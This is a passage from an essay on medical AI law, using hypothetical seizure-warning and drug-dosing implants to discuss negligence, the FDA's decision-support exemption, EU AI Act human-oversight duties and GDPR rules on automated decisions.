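Michael Froomkin and his co-authors took the opposing view in 2019. In a passage Berz quotes, they predicted that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some fields. This is plausible because new technology has changed what counts as competent care before. Few doctors today would defend a colleague who set a badly broken leg without an X-ray. Berz accepts that an algorithm could eventually become part of ordinary competent practice if doctors generally use it. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether proof of better performance is enough or whether doctors also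 need endorsement and an interpretable output.

### A doctor with no contrary evidence

Berz writes about diagnostic tools that doctors use alongside other evidence, but Ruth's implant is a harder test. Suppose the light turns red while she is at the swimming pool, and she calls her neurologist to ask whether she can finish her swim. He knows that seizures follow about 32% of such warnings and has no reason to doubt this one, but he tells her to keep swimming. She has a seizure in the water and nearly drowns.

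Even if NICE had endorsed the implant, Berz's conditions would not clearly give the neurologist a duty to follow its warning, because nobody could explain in clinical terms why the light turned red. Yet his advice was surely negligent. English courts consider how likely and serious a harm is and how burdensome it would be to prevent, and getting out of the pool would have taken Ruth a few minutes. Berz cites a case in which even a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient. The implant's record was enough to show that Ruth was in danger, so the neurologist didn't need an explanation of the warning.

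Suppose Ruth had asked instead whether to take her drug. For her, the drug is worth taking only if the risk of a seizure is above about 43%, so her doctor could reasonably have advised against it, even if she then had a seizure. Berz's main conclusion therefore still holds. A doctor with no contrary evidence has to respond reasonably to the algorithm's risk estimate, which may or may not mean recommending the treatment.

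Berz also suggests that when the consequences are grave and an output has no discernible rationale, a doctor may have to confirm it by conventional methods before relying on it. Ruth's neurologist has no conventional way to confirm the implant's warning. If a court required him to confirm it, he could be liable for following the warning as well as for ignoring it. It would be fairer to ask whether he knew the implant's record, looked for reported faults and considered what Ruth told him.

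A patient who sues must also prove that the negligence probably caused her injury. Ruth could prove this easily, because getting out of the pool would almost certainly have prevented her near-drowning. It is harder to prove with a drug. Suppose Anna's neurologist carelessly tells her not to take her drug, and she is hurt in a seizure. If the drug prevents 80% of seizures, she can show that it would probably have prevented this one. If it prevents only 40%, then however careless he was, her claim is likely to fail.

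The patient's best evidence may be the implant's recordings, which the manufacturer or the hospital controls. Berz argues that courts may draw inferences against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. In one English case, the court judged a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not carried out compulsory noise measurements. The same approach would stop a hospital from benefiting when it deletes the only record of what an implant did.

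### The American exemption for decision support

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which puts it outside the FDA's device rules. The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

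- It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from devices that take measurements.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

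A drug-interaction alert can meet all four criteria if it shows the doctor its sources. A seizure-warning implant fails the first because it analyses brain signals, and the third because it advises patients. It also fails the fourth, since the FDA thinks a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The FDA's examples show that its treatment of medical software depends partly on who uses it and how far ahead it predicts. An app that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes is a device, partly because its user isn't a health professional. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a doctor a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, based on facts such as weight and blood pressure. If the same software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, the rules would apply.

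The FDA can also regulate software for doctors as a device when nothing is urgent. In another example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA would regulate it because the doctor doesn't know exactly which information it used, whether the validation data represent her patients, or what most influenced the recommendation.

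Even if the company disclosed all of this, a doctor with no other evidence about the patient would still be relying primarily on the algorithm's output, although she could review how the developers built and tested it. The FDA's recommendations deal mostly with what the company discloses, but under the wording of the statute, software intended for this use should not qualify for the exemption.

A product outside the exemption is subject to the FDA's device rules rather than banned, which makes sense when the user can't check the output herself. But the original review may not cover later versions. Graber and Bailey report that between 1979 and 2012 the FDA approved 77 original applications for implanted heart devices and 5,829 supplementary ones, which did not include clinical data. Some changes may have been trivial, but a patient whose only evidence is an algorithm needs to know whether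 anyone has tested the version she is using.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Melbourne implant shows that it would also be useful to ask whether the user has any way to tell that an output is wrong.

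### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under medical device law. Implants and most diagnostic AI tools fall into this category. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

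- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias;
- disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

A hospital that uses such a system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay, and reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

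Some devices may be exempt from the rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redesigning existing products, but it also gives makers of older implants a reason to put off improvements. The timetable or the rules could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

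### Decisions made solely by a machine

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018, and the July amendment did not change it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It probably doesn't cover Anna's implant, since she chooses whether to take the drug. It probably does cover Clara's, although lawyers could dispute whether a single dose is significant enough.

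Because the implant uses health data, its automated decisions would normally be lawful only if Clara gave explicit consent or a law allowed the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Even with her consent, the organisation responsible must let her ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. She could use these rights to have the settings changed, but they can't undo a dose she has already received.

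A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a European hospital whose doctors nearly always followed an opioid risk score. European data protection authorities have also advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. They say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

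### What the overseer can contribute

Suppose the company responds by having Clara's neurologist approve each dose remotely. He has the authority and the training, but he usually has no relevant data beyond the signals the implant has already used. If he blocked 200 doses without further evidence, Clara would on average have needed 64 of them, or 32%, the same share as among the doses he allowed. Since an ordinary dose does Clara more good than harm on average, blocking these doses would leave her worse off.

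The neurologist could improve on the algorithm if he knew that the patient had just taken a sedative or that an electrode was broken. Over a longer period, he or an engineer can also do much of what Article 14 requires, such as reviewing the recordings for signs of decline, limiting the total dose and switching off automatic release. The Act allows oversight to vary with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a regulator could accept this kind of supervision instead of requiring approval for every dose. Accepting it would be more honest than treating the neurologist's signature as a check on each warning.

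Habli and colleagues make a compatible proposal about safety cases, the documents in which developers set out their evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They want developers to keep updating these documents after patients start using a system, because nobody can settle every safety question during design.

The AI Act requires hospitals and other professional users to appoint overseers, but it exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a company sold an implant directly to Marta without a clinic's involvement, there might be nobody with a duty to appoint an overseer for her. The company would still have to design the implant so that people could oversee it, and monitor its safety after the sale.
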